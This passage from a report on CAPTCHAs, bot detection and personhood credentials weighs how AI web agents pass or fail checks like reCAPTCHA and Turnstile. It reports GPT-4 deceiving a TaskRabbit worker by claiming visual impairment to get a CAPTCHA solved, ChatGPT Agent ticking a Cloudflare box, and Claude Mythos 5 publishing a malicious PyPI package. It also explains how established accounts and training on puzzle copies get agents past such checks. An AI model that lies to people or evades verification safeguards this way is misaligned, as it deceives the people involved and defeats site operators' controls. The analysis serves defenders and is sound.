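An invisible check can spare people a puzzle only if it looks for something they already have. An old Google account is a useful sign of a person because so many people have one and use it every day. But an agent working in such a person's browser has the same account, with its real history, so the check correctly recognises the account but wrongly classifies the agent as a person.

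Ousat and colleagues argue that this changes what an attacker pays for. An attacker has to buy each solved puzzle separately but can reuse an established account. If an account costs $10 and lasts for 10,000 visits, each visit costs a tenth of a cent, the same as the cheapest human-solved CAPTCHA in 2010. If the service stops trusting the account after 100 visits, the cost per visit rises to ten cents.

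A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because the agents with an established account scored 0.9 or 1.0 in the larger test, as high as any person can be expected to score.

### How defenders can respond

Defenders can combine the proxies, so that a program has to get all of them right. For example, an established account did not help the agent that failed Turnstile in every browser, because of the way it clicked. Fayolle and colleagues tried a combination of open-source defences, including a puzzle and proof-of-work, that stopped three of the six agents in every mode they tested.

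Requiring visitors to pass several checks also increases the share of people wrongly rejected. If three checks each wrongly reject 2% of people, and their mistakes are unrelated, a site that requires all three rejects nearly 6%. The site can reduce these rejections by asking visitors it is unsure about for further evidence instead of turning them away.

Reusing a trusted account spreads its cost over many uses, and a limit on each account restricts that reuse. If a ticket seller allows four tickets per account, a reseller who wants 1,000 needs 250 accounts. The limit works whether a person or a program is buying, so the seller doesn't have to tell them apart.

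However, a website can count only the accounts that people hold with it. It receives a reCAPTCHA score without learning which Google account helped to raise it, so only Google can notice when one account is used for thousands of visits to different sites. Ousat and colleagues completed 710 logins from the same trusted environment and the score never fell below 0.9, so their test did not reach any limit Google may have on such reuse.

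A site can also check again later. Wang and colleagues' program became more accurate as it received more data from a visit, so a shop could admit a visitor it was unsure about and decide at the payment page. This suits sites where browsing does little harm. It is less useful for a site that wants to stop agents from copying its pages, because the agent has already read them by then.

Puzzles can still be part of such a system. hCaptcha (2026) says that most visitors to its paying customers' sites never see one, and defends its puzzles as a way to raise attackers' costs and slow attacks. Evidence from solver services is consistent with that aim, since their passes for hCaptcha's difficult setting took well over a minute on average, compared with as little as four seconds for Turnstile.

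Ousat and colleagues recommend making trust harder to transfer from one device to another. In device attestation, a company such as Apple or Google vouches cryptographically for the device behind a request. An attacker who copied an account to a rack of servers would lose the benefit of the account's history. But attestation identifies only the device, so it would not distinguish an agent running on its owner's laptop from the owner.

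Cloudflare is developing a verification protocol with Shopify and three browser makers, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). The protocol, called PACT, was not yet in use at the end of July, as Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*. Manic points out that PACT forces websites to consider separately whether a visitor is a person and whether an agent has permission to be there, which they had always treated as one question.

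## Whether the leakage argument carries over from scripted bots to AI agents

The published oracle attacks begin with a program that knows almost nothing and can try thousands of times. An AI web agent arrives knowing a great deal, and its owner pays for every attempt. To see what that changes, it helps to break the leakage argument into five premises:

1. The service has to let the visitor find out whether it passed.
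2. The verdict depends on something hidden, such as a set of labels or a grading rule, that stays the same from one attempt to the next.
3. Attempts are cheap.
4. The visitor gets better between attempts.
5. The visitor was failing because it didn't know the hidden thing.

If all five hold, a persistent program eventually gets in. The argument can fail in two ways. If attempts are expensive or the visitor never improves, the leak is hard to use and the site is safer. If the visitor could already pass without the leak, fixing it won't keep that visitor out.

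### Can a service hide its verdict?

Hernández-Castro and colleagues call direct feedback "unavoidable by nature", but a site can at least react less predictably. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, describes what Cloudflare calls the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". If bots always get the same response, such as an error page, developers can probe the defence until they understand how it works. Cloudflare plans to let websites respond to suspected bots at random, blocking some, challenging others and admitting the rest.

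Suppose a site admits every visit it doesn't suspect and a random third of those it does. A bot then learns little from one admission, but a suspected bot would be admitted three times in a row only 1 time in 27. The bot therefore needs about three attempts, instead of one, to learn whether it is suspected. But the site also admits a third of the visits it thought were automated.

Agents can recognise some verdicts that scripts would miss. A script recognises only the responses its author foresaw, while an agent that unexpectedly has to confirm an email address may infer that the site has flagged it as suspicious. But agents also miss verdicts when they fail to submit an answer. The small open model that Zhang and colleagues started from submitted one in only about a fifth of its runs, so the rest produced no verdict to learn from. On balance, the leakage argument's premise holds about as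 well for agents as for scripts.

### What stays the same between attempts

A service can try to avoid reusing any hidden information. Hernández-Castro and colleagues mention DeepCAPTCHA, a design that discards each picture after one use and fetches new ones from the internet. This would make memorised labels useless, but it would hardly affect an agent that can recognise pictures it has never seen. The type of task still recurs, and the agent learned how to do it before encountering the test.

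Unlike a CAPTCHA, *Proof-of-Agentness* is for sites that welcome AI agents but not simple scripts. The service fills a story template from a private library with random names and figures, then asks a question about the result. It computes the correct answer from the same figures, so nobody has to label anything. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly.

*Proof-of-Agentness* warns that visitors who see enough of these challenges could reconstruct the templates, and a script with fixed rules could then answer them. It recommends replacing the library from time to time. Because the challenges themselves leak the templates, the leakage argument applies fully to scripts, which the templates' secrecy was keeping out. It does not apply to agents, since they can answer by reading the story without knowing the template.

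### What an attempt costs

A script can make each attempt almost for free, but an agent has to run a large model every time. The story questions in *Proof-of-Agentness* took an average of 1,647 tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill usage. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is about 0.8 cents per question, or eight times the lowest price of a human-solved CAPTCHA in 2010.

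Visual puzzles can cost much more. Based on the figures in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, an attempt cost about 1.3 cents with Gemini 3 Flash and $23 with GPT-5.2. The trap-image attack needed about 70,000 attempts in its early simulation, which at these prices would cost about $880 with Gemini and $1.6 million with GPT-5.2. An agent that took 67 seconds per attempt, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on a rotation puzzle, would need 54 days to make that many attempts one after another.

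An attacker could avoid most of this expense by probing with a script and giving the agent only the results. The trap-image simulations used an ordinary picture classifier. But this is the old scripted attack, and the agent adds nothing to the learning. Fresh pictures and limits on attempts work as well or as badly against the script as they did before.

The cost of an attempt also matters much less to someone who only wants to pass, since an agent that passes 60% of the time needs only 1.7 attempts on average. High costs therefore do more to protect a site's hidden labels than to keep agents out.

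### How a visitor improves

The program in an oracle attack updates itself after each pass. A deployed AI model usually can't, because its developer leaves its weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged until the next version. Unless the agent's software saves notes, it starts each session with the same skill.

An agent can react to what happens within a session, but it doesn't always do so. Song and colleagues check, among other things, whether an agent is stuck repeating the same mistake.

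According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent's browser keeps its cookies between sessions, as an ordinary browser does. Since reCAPTCHA gives so much weight to a browser's history, an agent's tenth visit might go better than its first even if the model has learned nothing in between.

Developers can also train a model on copies of the puzzles before it visits a real site. Zhang and colleagues did this with 50,000 puzzles of their own, most of them built from computer-generated pictures. Their own server graded every answer, and none went to a live CAPTCHA service. They first trained a small open model on solutions to 12,000 of the puzzles, with each step explained. This raised its pass rate on new puzzles from 11.4% to 70.5%. They then trained it further with a reward based on the server's grading, and the rate rose to 71.7%.

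Practice with verdicts accounted for only 1.2 of the 60 percentage points gained. That probably understates how much a model can learn from verdicts, because training on worked solutions had already produced the easy gains. But the reward also depended on how close a wrong answer was, which a real service would have no reason to reveal. Much of the improvement came from learning to finish the task. After the first stage of training, the model submitted an answer in 97% of runs.

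In the same experiment, retrying helped the model even though it learned nothing between attempts. It passed 70.5% of the puzzles with one attempt at each and 86.0% with five. If its failures had been random, five attempts would have raised the pass rate to 99.8%. It must have failed some puzzles repeatedly, so unlimited retries would not have got it through all of them.

Copies are imperfect substitutes for real CAPTCHAs. The trained model passed only 20.0% of the puzzles in Halligan, a separate collection that includes puzzles derived from those on real websites. Zhang and colleagues also report that another team's training made models worse at some kinds of puzzle they had not practised. A model also can't learn how a service judges pointer movements from a copy that doesn't record them. The trained model's clicks and drags were single commands, with no path between the start and the end.

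Even so, training on copies removes a site's main chance to defend itself. A service under an oracle attack can notice thousands of failures and limit them. Here the failures all happened on the researchers' own server, and the model would reach a live service only after it had improved.

### What keeps an agent out

The last premise, that the visitor fails because it doesn't know the hidden thing, is the one most often false for agents. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right animal every time but placed a dot on the correct spot in only 15.5% of attempts. Telling it the coordinates of one spot would not have helped with the next puzzle, because the spot moves. It needed to place the dot more accurately, a skill it would learn only slowly from verdicts.

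Some researchers think this kind of puzzle is obsolete. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes another test for recognising agents, argues that modern CAPTCHAs set problems that are easy for people and AI alike, so the only way left to tell them apart is to spot unusual behaviour. If that is right, the premise might hold again in a new form. The service would hide its rule for what counts as human behaviour, and an agent would fail because it didn't know the rule.

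The browser tests by Ousat and colleagues support the leakage argument for Turnstile but contradict it for reCAPTCHA v3. If Turnstile rejects an agent because of the way it clicks, a developer could learn this from the verdicts and change the software. But learning that reCAPTCHA v3 favors established accounts doesn't give an agent one, and an agent that works in its owner's everyday browser already has one without learning anything from the verdicts.

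The leakage argument therefore still applies to agents when a check is based on how they move and click. It is now largely irrelevant to the picture tests it was first about, because an agent that can already name every object in the grid doesn't need to learn the labels, so hiding them better won't stop it.

### Agents that decline

Unlike scripted bots, some AI agents refuse to try. Ousat and colleagues gave several ready-made agents 20 attempts at each of the study's login pages and told them to solve any challenge that appeared. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, declined every time and cited concerns about bypassing the login process. Another agent, Manus, tried every time and never got in. A website would record no successful logins from either agent. The researchers attribute Comet's result to a safety policy, so it isn't evidence that Comet couldn't have passed.

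Policies differ even between products from the same company. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns users that a task may stop if a website presents a CAPTCHA. But in July 2025, Reddit users posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ticking Cloudflare's "I am not a robot" box itself. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) recorded the episode as a potential hazard, without independent confirmation.

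A site that wants no agents benefits from refusals. If most people use agents that stop at a CAPTCHA, even an easy puzzle will keep out most agent traffic. But a spammer will choose an agent that doesn't stop. Suppose that of 100 agent visits, 90 are by agents that decline and 10 are by agents that try and pass 60% of the time. If five of the visits are abusive, all by agents that try, the CAPTCHA stops 94 visits but only two of the abusive ones. Abuse rises from 5% of all agent visits to 50% of those that get through.

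An agent's refusal to solve a CAPTCHA also doesn't depend on the puzzle. An agent that stops at a CAPTCHA might stop just as readily at a notice saying that the site doesn't accept agents, which would take human visitors far less time. A notice wouldn't stop scripts, so a site that wants to keep out both would still need another defense.

### Agents acting for someone who is entitled to the service

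Comet was cautious at login pages, but it visited Amazon's store against Amazon's wishes. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

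The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court lifted the ban on August 4, 2026. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the court's reasoning. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word as referring to a person. Comet's assistant sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity and receives instructions, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon and that the assistant was a tool. It left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

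The court attributed the visit to the person who asked for it, whereas a CAPTCHA tests whatever does the clicking. The ruling doesn't oblige websites to admit agents, though. Ropes & Gray stress that the ruling depends on how Comet works, and that a court might treat an agent differently if its developer's servers contacted Amazon directly. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service as a contract.

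This difference matters because the leakage argument counts every pass by a program as a failure of the test. When a customer's agent buys something the customer is free to buy, letting the agent in may be the correct result. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that there is no meaningful difference between an assistant booking concert tickets and a person booking them by hand. It says a site needs to know other things, such as whether a visit is an attack or whether someone is cheating the site's advertisers.

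Site owners can reasonably reply that someone entitled to read an article may not be entitled to send a program that takes the text and never displays the advertisements that pay for it. Cloudflare acknowledges this problem too. But a CAPTCHA doesn't solve it, since a person who uses an ad blocker will pass.

Sites that welcome customers' agents still have to keep out scripts, so they have to tell apart three groups (people, agents and scripts) instead of two. *Proof-of-Agentness* includes a small study of 720 visits to shopping pages by twelve people, six set-ups of ordinary bots and three of agents. Four classifiers put an average of 95.8% of visits in the right group. The result is encouraging, but twelve people can't represent the range of ways the public uses a website.

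### Three cases that test the word "human"

In each of the following cases, a person and an agent share the work, so it isn't obvious whether the visitor is human. It is easier to say what the site's operators wanted to find out and whether their check could detect it.

Suppose a blind woman asks an agent to complete an application for housing benefit. The housing office wants to know that the applicant exists, qualifies and has not applied before. A picture puzzle tests whether the visitor can see the pictures and click on them. The applicant can't, but her agent might be able to. If the agent passes, the office correctly concludes that the applicant is real, but only by luck, because the puzzle tested her software. If the agent fails or declines, the office has turned away someone it is meant to serve.

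An invisible check would not do much better. It might admit her if the agent works in the browser she uses every day, and reject her if the agent runs on a remote computer. Cloudflare cites a visually impaired person using a screen reader as one example of how the patterns that mark human visitors have changed. Neither kind of check reveals whether she has applied before, so the office would have to look in its own records.

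In the second case, a person ticks the box and then hands over to an agent. Some products are designed for this. OpenAI's agent lets the user take control, complete a step and hand control back, and then tries to continue from where it stopped. Suppose a shop with a limited supply of trainers wants to know whether a person is choosing and buying them. The check shows that a person ticked the box, but that may have been before the agent did any shopping.

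Lee and Elmore report that Cloudflare sees such changes of control across its network, with behaviour often shifting from human to agent and back during one visit. The company's Precursor system monitors visits from start to finish, and made 206 million assessments on more than 73,000 sites in a single day. Monitoring of this kind can show that an agent has taken over, but not whether the man asked the agent to buy one pair or forty, or whether he is still watching.

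The shop can limit how much this matters. *Proof-of-Agentness* recommends, for its own test, that each pass should apply to only one visitor and one action, and should expire. If the shop accepted each pass for only one purchase within five minutes, the man's tick would allow about as much as he probably intended. He would have to return for every further purchase, which customers with honest agents might find tiresome.

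In the third case, the agent hires a person. The best-known example involves GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. According to a retelling on the website assistouest.fr, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker suspected that the client was an AI, the model replied that it was visually impaired. The lie was plausible because people like the housing applicant do need this help.

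Suppose a site uses a CAPTCHA on its sign-up page to check whether a person will be using the new account. As with a solver service, a pass shows only that somebody solved the puzzle, and that person may never see the account. The only difference is that a program decided to order the solution.

A picture test can return the same verdict for the man buying trainers and the TaskRabbit worker, because in both cases a person solves the puzzle and a program does everything else. But the man chose the purchase, will pay for it and can be held to the shop's rules, whereas the worker was paid for a minute's work. To tell them apart, a site would need evidence connecting the person to the account, such as a payment card or a proof of identity that a stranger would not hand over for a small fee.

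## Proof of personhood: what a credential proves and what it can leak

A site may want to verify any of four claims about the person behind an account. The claims sound alike, so the site can easily get proof of one and mistake it for proof of another.

| Claim | Typical evidence | What may still be going on |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has just done a human task | A solved picture puzzle | A program paid a stranger to solve it |
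| A living body is in front of a sensor | A camera check on a moving face | The same person has signed up 50 times |
| The holder is a person with a limited number of credentials | A personhood credential | The holder has lent it to someone else |
| The holder is a particular named individual | A passport check | That individual has handed the account to a program |

A ticket seller who wants to stop one buyer from taking 1,000 seats needs to know only that each person can get a limited number of credentials, while a bank opening an account needs the customer's name. Checks for a living body have become less reliable. Staff who verified people by video used to ask them to turn their heads, because a recording couldn't respond. AI-generated faces can increasingly respond to such requests, according to Adler, Hitzig and colleagues in *Personhood credentials* (2024).

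### Issuing and presenting a credential

A personhood credential certifies that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. The issuer could be a government, a company or a charity. Adler and colleagues base the idea on AI systems' inability to pass as people offline or break well-designed cryptography.

To enrol someone, the issuer has to establish that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. It can check an existing identifier, such as a tax number, and mark that number as used without recording which credential was issued for it. It can measure part of the body, such as the iris, and search for a match among earlier applicants. Or it can ask people it already trusts to vouch for the applicant. Vouching is good evidence that someone is real but poor evidence that they have not enrolled before, because a person with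 two separate circles of friends could get a credential through each.

The applicant then creates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials, and only the applicant knows the private key.

When the holder visits a website, their device uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which one. This alone would let one person open many accounts, because the site couldn't tell whether two proofs came from the same holder. The device therefore also computes a number, called a nullifier, from the credential and the site's identity. The same credential always produces the same nullifier at that site, so the site can detect a second sign-up or keep out someone it has banned. The nullifier is different at every other site, so two sites can't compare nullifiers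 to find the users they share.

Credentials also expire, or require the holder to prove themselves again, which limits how long a thief can use one. Recovering a lost credential is harder, because an issuer that keeps no record of who got which credential can't easily cancel the right one when a phone goes missing. But if the issuer hands out replacements too readily, one person can collect several.

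### World ID in late 2026

World ID was the largest system of this kind in 2024, with 6 million sign-ups, although Adler and colleagues don't judge whether it meets their definition. Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, photographs each person's face and irises with a spherical device called the Orb. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes the project's recent move into workplaces. Sam Altman, who co-founded the project, also runs OpenAI, whose products make convincing fake people easier to produce.

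By July 2026, Orbs had verified more than 18 million of the more than 39 million people who had joined World's network, according to a press release from Eightco (2026), an investor in the project. Growth appears to have slowed, since The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) had already reported close to 18 million in March. Eightco also counts 475 million uses of World ID proofs in three years, or about 26 per verified person, so most holders can't be using theirs every day.

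World used to attract people by giving them its own cryptocurrency, but it is now winding this down and selling verification to businesses, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. In April it upgraded its protocol and began to open-source it so that any app could use it, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In October it released an identity app in more than 150 countries. The app holds three types of proof, and the Proof of Human type still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A site that accepts World ID therefore has to know which type of proof it is getting.

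The same month, World made a check for video calls available to Zoom's business customers. It compares three images of the participant's face: the one the Orb took, a live selfie, and frames from the call. If they match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's video. This combines a personhood credential with a check for a living body, so a borrowed credential should fail unless the lender's face is on the call.

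However, Torpey reports that one check keeps the badge active on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and that an employer can extend this to 30 days. A badge shown on a call may therefore be based on a selfie taken weeks earlier.

World promotes the product by citing a 2024 fraud in which an employee at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call where every other participant was a deepfake. The face match would make that fraud harder, because an impostor's face on the call would have to match their own Orb image. But the badge doesn't show the person's name, so it helps much less on a call between strangers than on one where the employee knows what the finance director looks like.

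World also offers banks tools that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. World had not named a bank as a customer when it launched them.

### What enrolment can leak

A biometric system computes how similar two measurements are and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. If it reveals the score, someone can learn from it much as a program learns from a risk score. The standard remedy for this well-known weakness is to withhold the score or round it so coarsely that small improvements don't show.

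A plain yes or no still leaks information, but more slowly than a score. Suppose the numbers are the same as for reCAPTCHA, where noticing a rise from 1% to 2% took about 210 attempts with a score and 2,300 without one. A program that submits images over the internet could make either number of attempts quickly unless the service limited it. An applicant who had to appear at a scanner in person once a day would need about seven months with a score and more than six years without one.

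Someone who has stolen a phone tries to pass later checks as its owner, but someone enrolling for a second credential has to avoid matching any record, including their own, because a match leads to a refusal. Avoiding a match is difficult at a scanner the issuer controls, since the applicant has to alter an eye or fool the sensor instead of editing a picture.

Refusals can leak information about people as well. If an issuer rejects an applicant as a duplicate, it confirms that this person already has a credential. This does no harm when only the applicant learns it, but if anyone could submit a photograph and get the same answer, a hostile government could use the service to find out which of its citizens had enrolled.

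A duplicate check is also more likely to wrongly refuse a new applicant as more people enrol. Suppose two different people's irises wrongly match once in a billion comparisons. An applicant compared with 18 million people then has about a 1.8% chance of being wrongly refused. With a billion people enrolled, the chance rises to about 63%. If wrong matches occurred once in a trillion comparisons instead, it would be about 0.1% with a billion enrolled. An issuer that wants to enrol most of the world therefore needs an extremely accurate measurement or another way to settle disputed cases.

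A document check leaks less to a forger if a computer can verify the document cryptographically. Some national identity cards and passports contain a chip with data signed by the issuing state, and a forger can't gradually improve a false signature. A photograph of a document is much weaker evidence. Adler and colleagues point out that AI can produce a realistic selfie of any person holding a supposed driving licence. A service that explains why it rejected such a picture helps honest applicants retake a blurry photograph, but may also help a forger correct a mistake.

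### Why a key can't be learned from failures

Presenting a credential differs from solving a CAPTCHA because the hidden information is a private key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. After a million failed guesses, an attacker has excluded about 3 in 10³³ of them. A program that made a billion guesses per second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find the key.

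The number of possible values explains only part of the difference. A challenge with 22 pictures has 4.2 million possible answers, so if a service kept repeating it, a million different wrong answers would exclude almost a quarter of them. But a program rarely has to search that way, because it can start with a good guess at what the pictures show. A random key has no meaning, so knowing how people see the world doesn't help anyone guess it. An attempt with 127 of the 128 bits right also fails in the same way as one with none right, so the attacker can't tell it was close.

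All four conditions for a successful oracle attack on a CAPTCHA can therefore hold without helping the attacker.

A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the holder has a valid key, so a website trying to steal the credential could collect a million successful proofs from the same person without getting any closer to the key.

These guarantees depend on sound mathematics and careful programming. An attacker who found a fast way to compute private keys from public ones wouldn't need to learn from the verifier's verdicts. Software can also leak what the mathematics protects. Some older encryption systems returned different errors for different kinds of failure, and attackers used the differences to decrypt secret messages. To prevent this kind of leak, a well-built verifier responds to every invalid proof in the same way.

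A credential can leak personal information even if its key has no flaw. A proof shows that the holder belongs to a group, and the smaller the group, the more the proof reveals about who the holder is. World has 18 million verified people, so proving membership does little to identify any one of them. If a housing association issued credentials to its 40 tenants, each proof would narrow the visitor down to one of 40. Adler and colleagues also warn that an issuer could link a credential to a person through a detail such as the time of issue.

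### Lending, selling and delegating

Using someone else's credential is usually easier than attacking one. The holder can lend it, sell it, or let an AI agent use it, or a thief can steal the phone it is stored on. In each case the proof remains valid, and the website detects nothing wrong. A personhood credential therefore links a request to a person but does not prove that a person is making it.

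Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites let each credential verify unlimited accounts. People would verify account after account for AI systems to use, just as workers at solver services pass CAPTCHAs for programs. If a little cryptocurrency persuaded many people to let World scan their eyes, a small fee might persuade some of them to lend out the credential they received.

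Lending a credential to an agent can be legitimate, as with the blind woman who asks software to complete her housing application. In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, a toolkit that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent, which can then show that a human backs it. Snow (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that a company founded to protect people from bots was now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity".

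Adler and colleagues see a benefit in such delegation. If an agent causes harm and its owner does nothing, the site can suspend the owner's credential without knowing whose it is. The site can also discover that five apparently independent bidders in an auction are agents of the same person. They also argue from economics that even if disclosure is voluntary, honest agents will want to show a credential, so agents without one will come to look suspicious.

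That last argument works only if most honest people can get a credential. Orbs have verified about 0.2% of the world's population, so today we can infer almost nothing about an agent's owner from a missing World ID.

A credential is less help to a site that wants no agents at all. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating service that forbids its verified members to let AI write their messages. A member can verify an account honestly and hand it over to an AI the next day. To detect this, the service would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, and the credential was supposed to replace such behavioural checks.

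### What a limit per person achieves

A credential that people can lend may still greatly reduce abuse if each one can be used only a few times. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. If the government had accepted only one comment per credential, whoever ran those bots would have needed credentials from nearly 18 million people, about as many as World has verified worldwide.

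Limiting each credential to one account also makes it much more expensive to get accounts in bulk. One worker at a solver service can pass thousands of CAPTCHAs, and at the lowest price in 2010, enough passes for 10,000 accounts cost $10. Under the limit, a buyer needs 10,000 people to lend their credentials. If each asks for $10, the total is $100,000. The buyer also has to find new lenders whenever the site bans the accounts, and lenders risk losing their own access to the site.

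The limit loosens if a site accepts several issuers. Suppose a forum recognises five issuers and allows three accounts per credential. One person can then open 15 accounts, and an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts needs 667 people to lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues still favour several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over its users. They accept people holding a handful of credentials each, as long as nobody can hold hundreds.

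These limits apply separately at each site. A lender could sell one account at each of 1,000 sites, and no site would notice, because the nullifiers that stop sites from tracking honest people also hide the lender. An expiry date limits this somewhat, and so does checking the holder's face, but frequent face checks would make the system more intrusive for everyone.

Limiting accounts per person also does little against harm that requires only one account. Claude Mythos 5 needed a single account to publish its malicious package on PyPI. Requiring a personhood credential would have stopped the model only if it couldn't find a person to lend it one. A fraudster with one verified dating profile can still deceive people, though not with hundreds of profiles at once.

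### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

The cryptography protects people when they use a credential, but they have to trust the issuer when they enrol. Several authorities have found fault with how World enrolled people. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024 and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data in May 2025 because the offer of cryptocurrency had induced people to consent. Torpey reports that the Philippines' privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion in October 2025.

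World replies that people don't have to hand their photographs to Altman or anyone at the company. The signed Orb image used for face checks stays on the user's phone, and World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, points to the company's open-source code. This is a partial answer, because although outside experts can read the code, Adler and colleagues note that publishing a scanner's design doesn't fully settle whether the devices contain a back door. Ending the token payments would address the consent objection for future users, but not for those who already enrolled to get the tokens.

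Issuers can avoid biometrics by relying on government documents, but about 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential that depends on one. Biometrics reach more people because nearly everyone has a face, a fingerprint or an iris to measure. However, some eye conditions make an iris scan impossible, and accuracy can vary between demographic groups. A site can reduce the harm of excluding people by making the credential optional, perhaps as a way to skip a puzzle. It still has to decide how to treat visitors without one, who will include bots.

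People may also speak less freely if they fear that a credential links their words to their identity. The system is designed to prevent that link, but few people can check the cryptography themselves. Adler and colleagues point out that governments could also withhold credentials from dissidents, whose words would then look like the work of bots. If there were several independent issuers, dissidents refused by one could apply to another, though a government can ban an issuer's scanners from its territory.

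Issuers also have power over websites. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist and use or sell them. Websites would receive only valid proofs, so their per-person limits wouldn't work. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, which should make such fraud easier to discover but don't make it impossible.

Some of the paper's contributors had an interest in the subject. Its authors include OpenAI staff, and its acknowledgments list an employee of Tools for Humanity who contributed ideas. The paper discloses the connection through Altman and says it endorses no particular system. The case for limits per person doesn't depend on who makes it, but the connection is a good reason to want independent evidence of how well World ID works.

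### Agents that sign their requests

A site can ask agents to identify themselves instead of asking people to prove that they are people. Bots have long been able to include a name with each request, but any other program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing, replaces the name with a signature.

The operator of an agent publishes its public keys at a standard web address and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key. Each request can also include the address of the keys. The website fetches the right public key and checks the signature. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a working group draft from September, defines the format but is not yet a finished standard. It replaced an earlier proposal by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

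A signature is as hard to guess as a personhood credential, and a forger learns just as little from failed attempts. Unlike the credential, it identifies the operator responsible for an agent. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that a particular customer sent it. An agent could carry a signature from its operator and a personhood credential from its owner, and a site might reasonably want both.

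Signing identifies only the agents that choose to sign. A spammer has no reason to, and a missing signature isn't suspicious, because people's browsers don't sign their requests this way either. Suppose 60 of every 100 visits come from people, 25 from agents that sign and 15 from programs that don't. If the site sets aside the signed visits, 15 of the remaining 75 are automated, or 20% instead of 40%. The site still has to find those 15 by other means, and they are probably the ones it most wants to find.

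Operators' willingness to have their agents sign also depends on how sites treat agents that do. Operators will want a signature if it gets their agents through faster, but even an honest operator has a reason not to sign if a site uses the signature to turn the agent away.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are in this position, because Amazon wanted Comet's visits labelled so it could block them. A signature standard would not have changed Perplexity's refusal, since both companies knew whose agent it was and disagreed about whether it had permission.

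The law has not settled it either. In August, the appeals court that lifted the ban on Comet found that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court also weighed the public interest, saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

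Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost. The August ruling ended only the temporary ban, as Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) pointed out, so the lawsuit continues, but Comet can keep shopping on Amazon for its users in the meantime.

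For now, a retailer in Amazon's position can't count on hacking law to make AI agents identify themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further and concludes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar, which is a lot to infer from a preliminary ruling about one agent. A retailer can still refuse agents that identify themselves, but that gives other agents another reason not to identify themselves.
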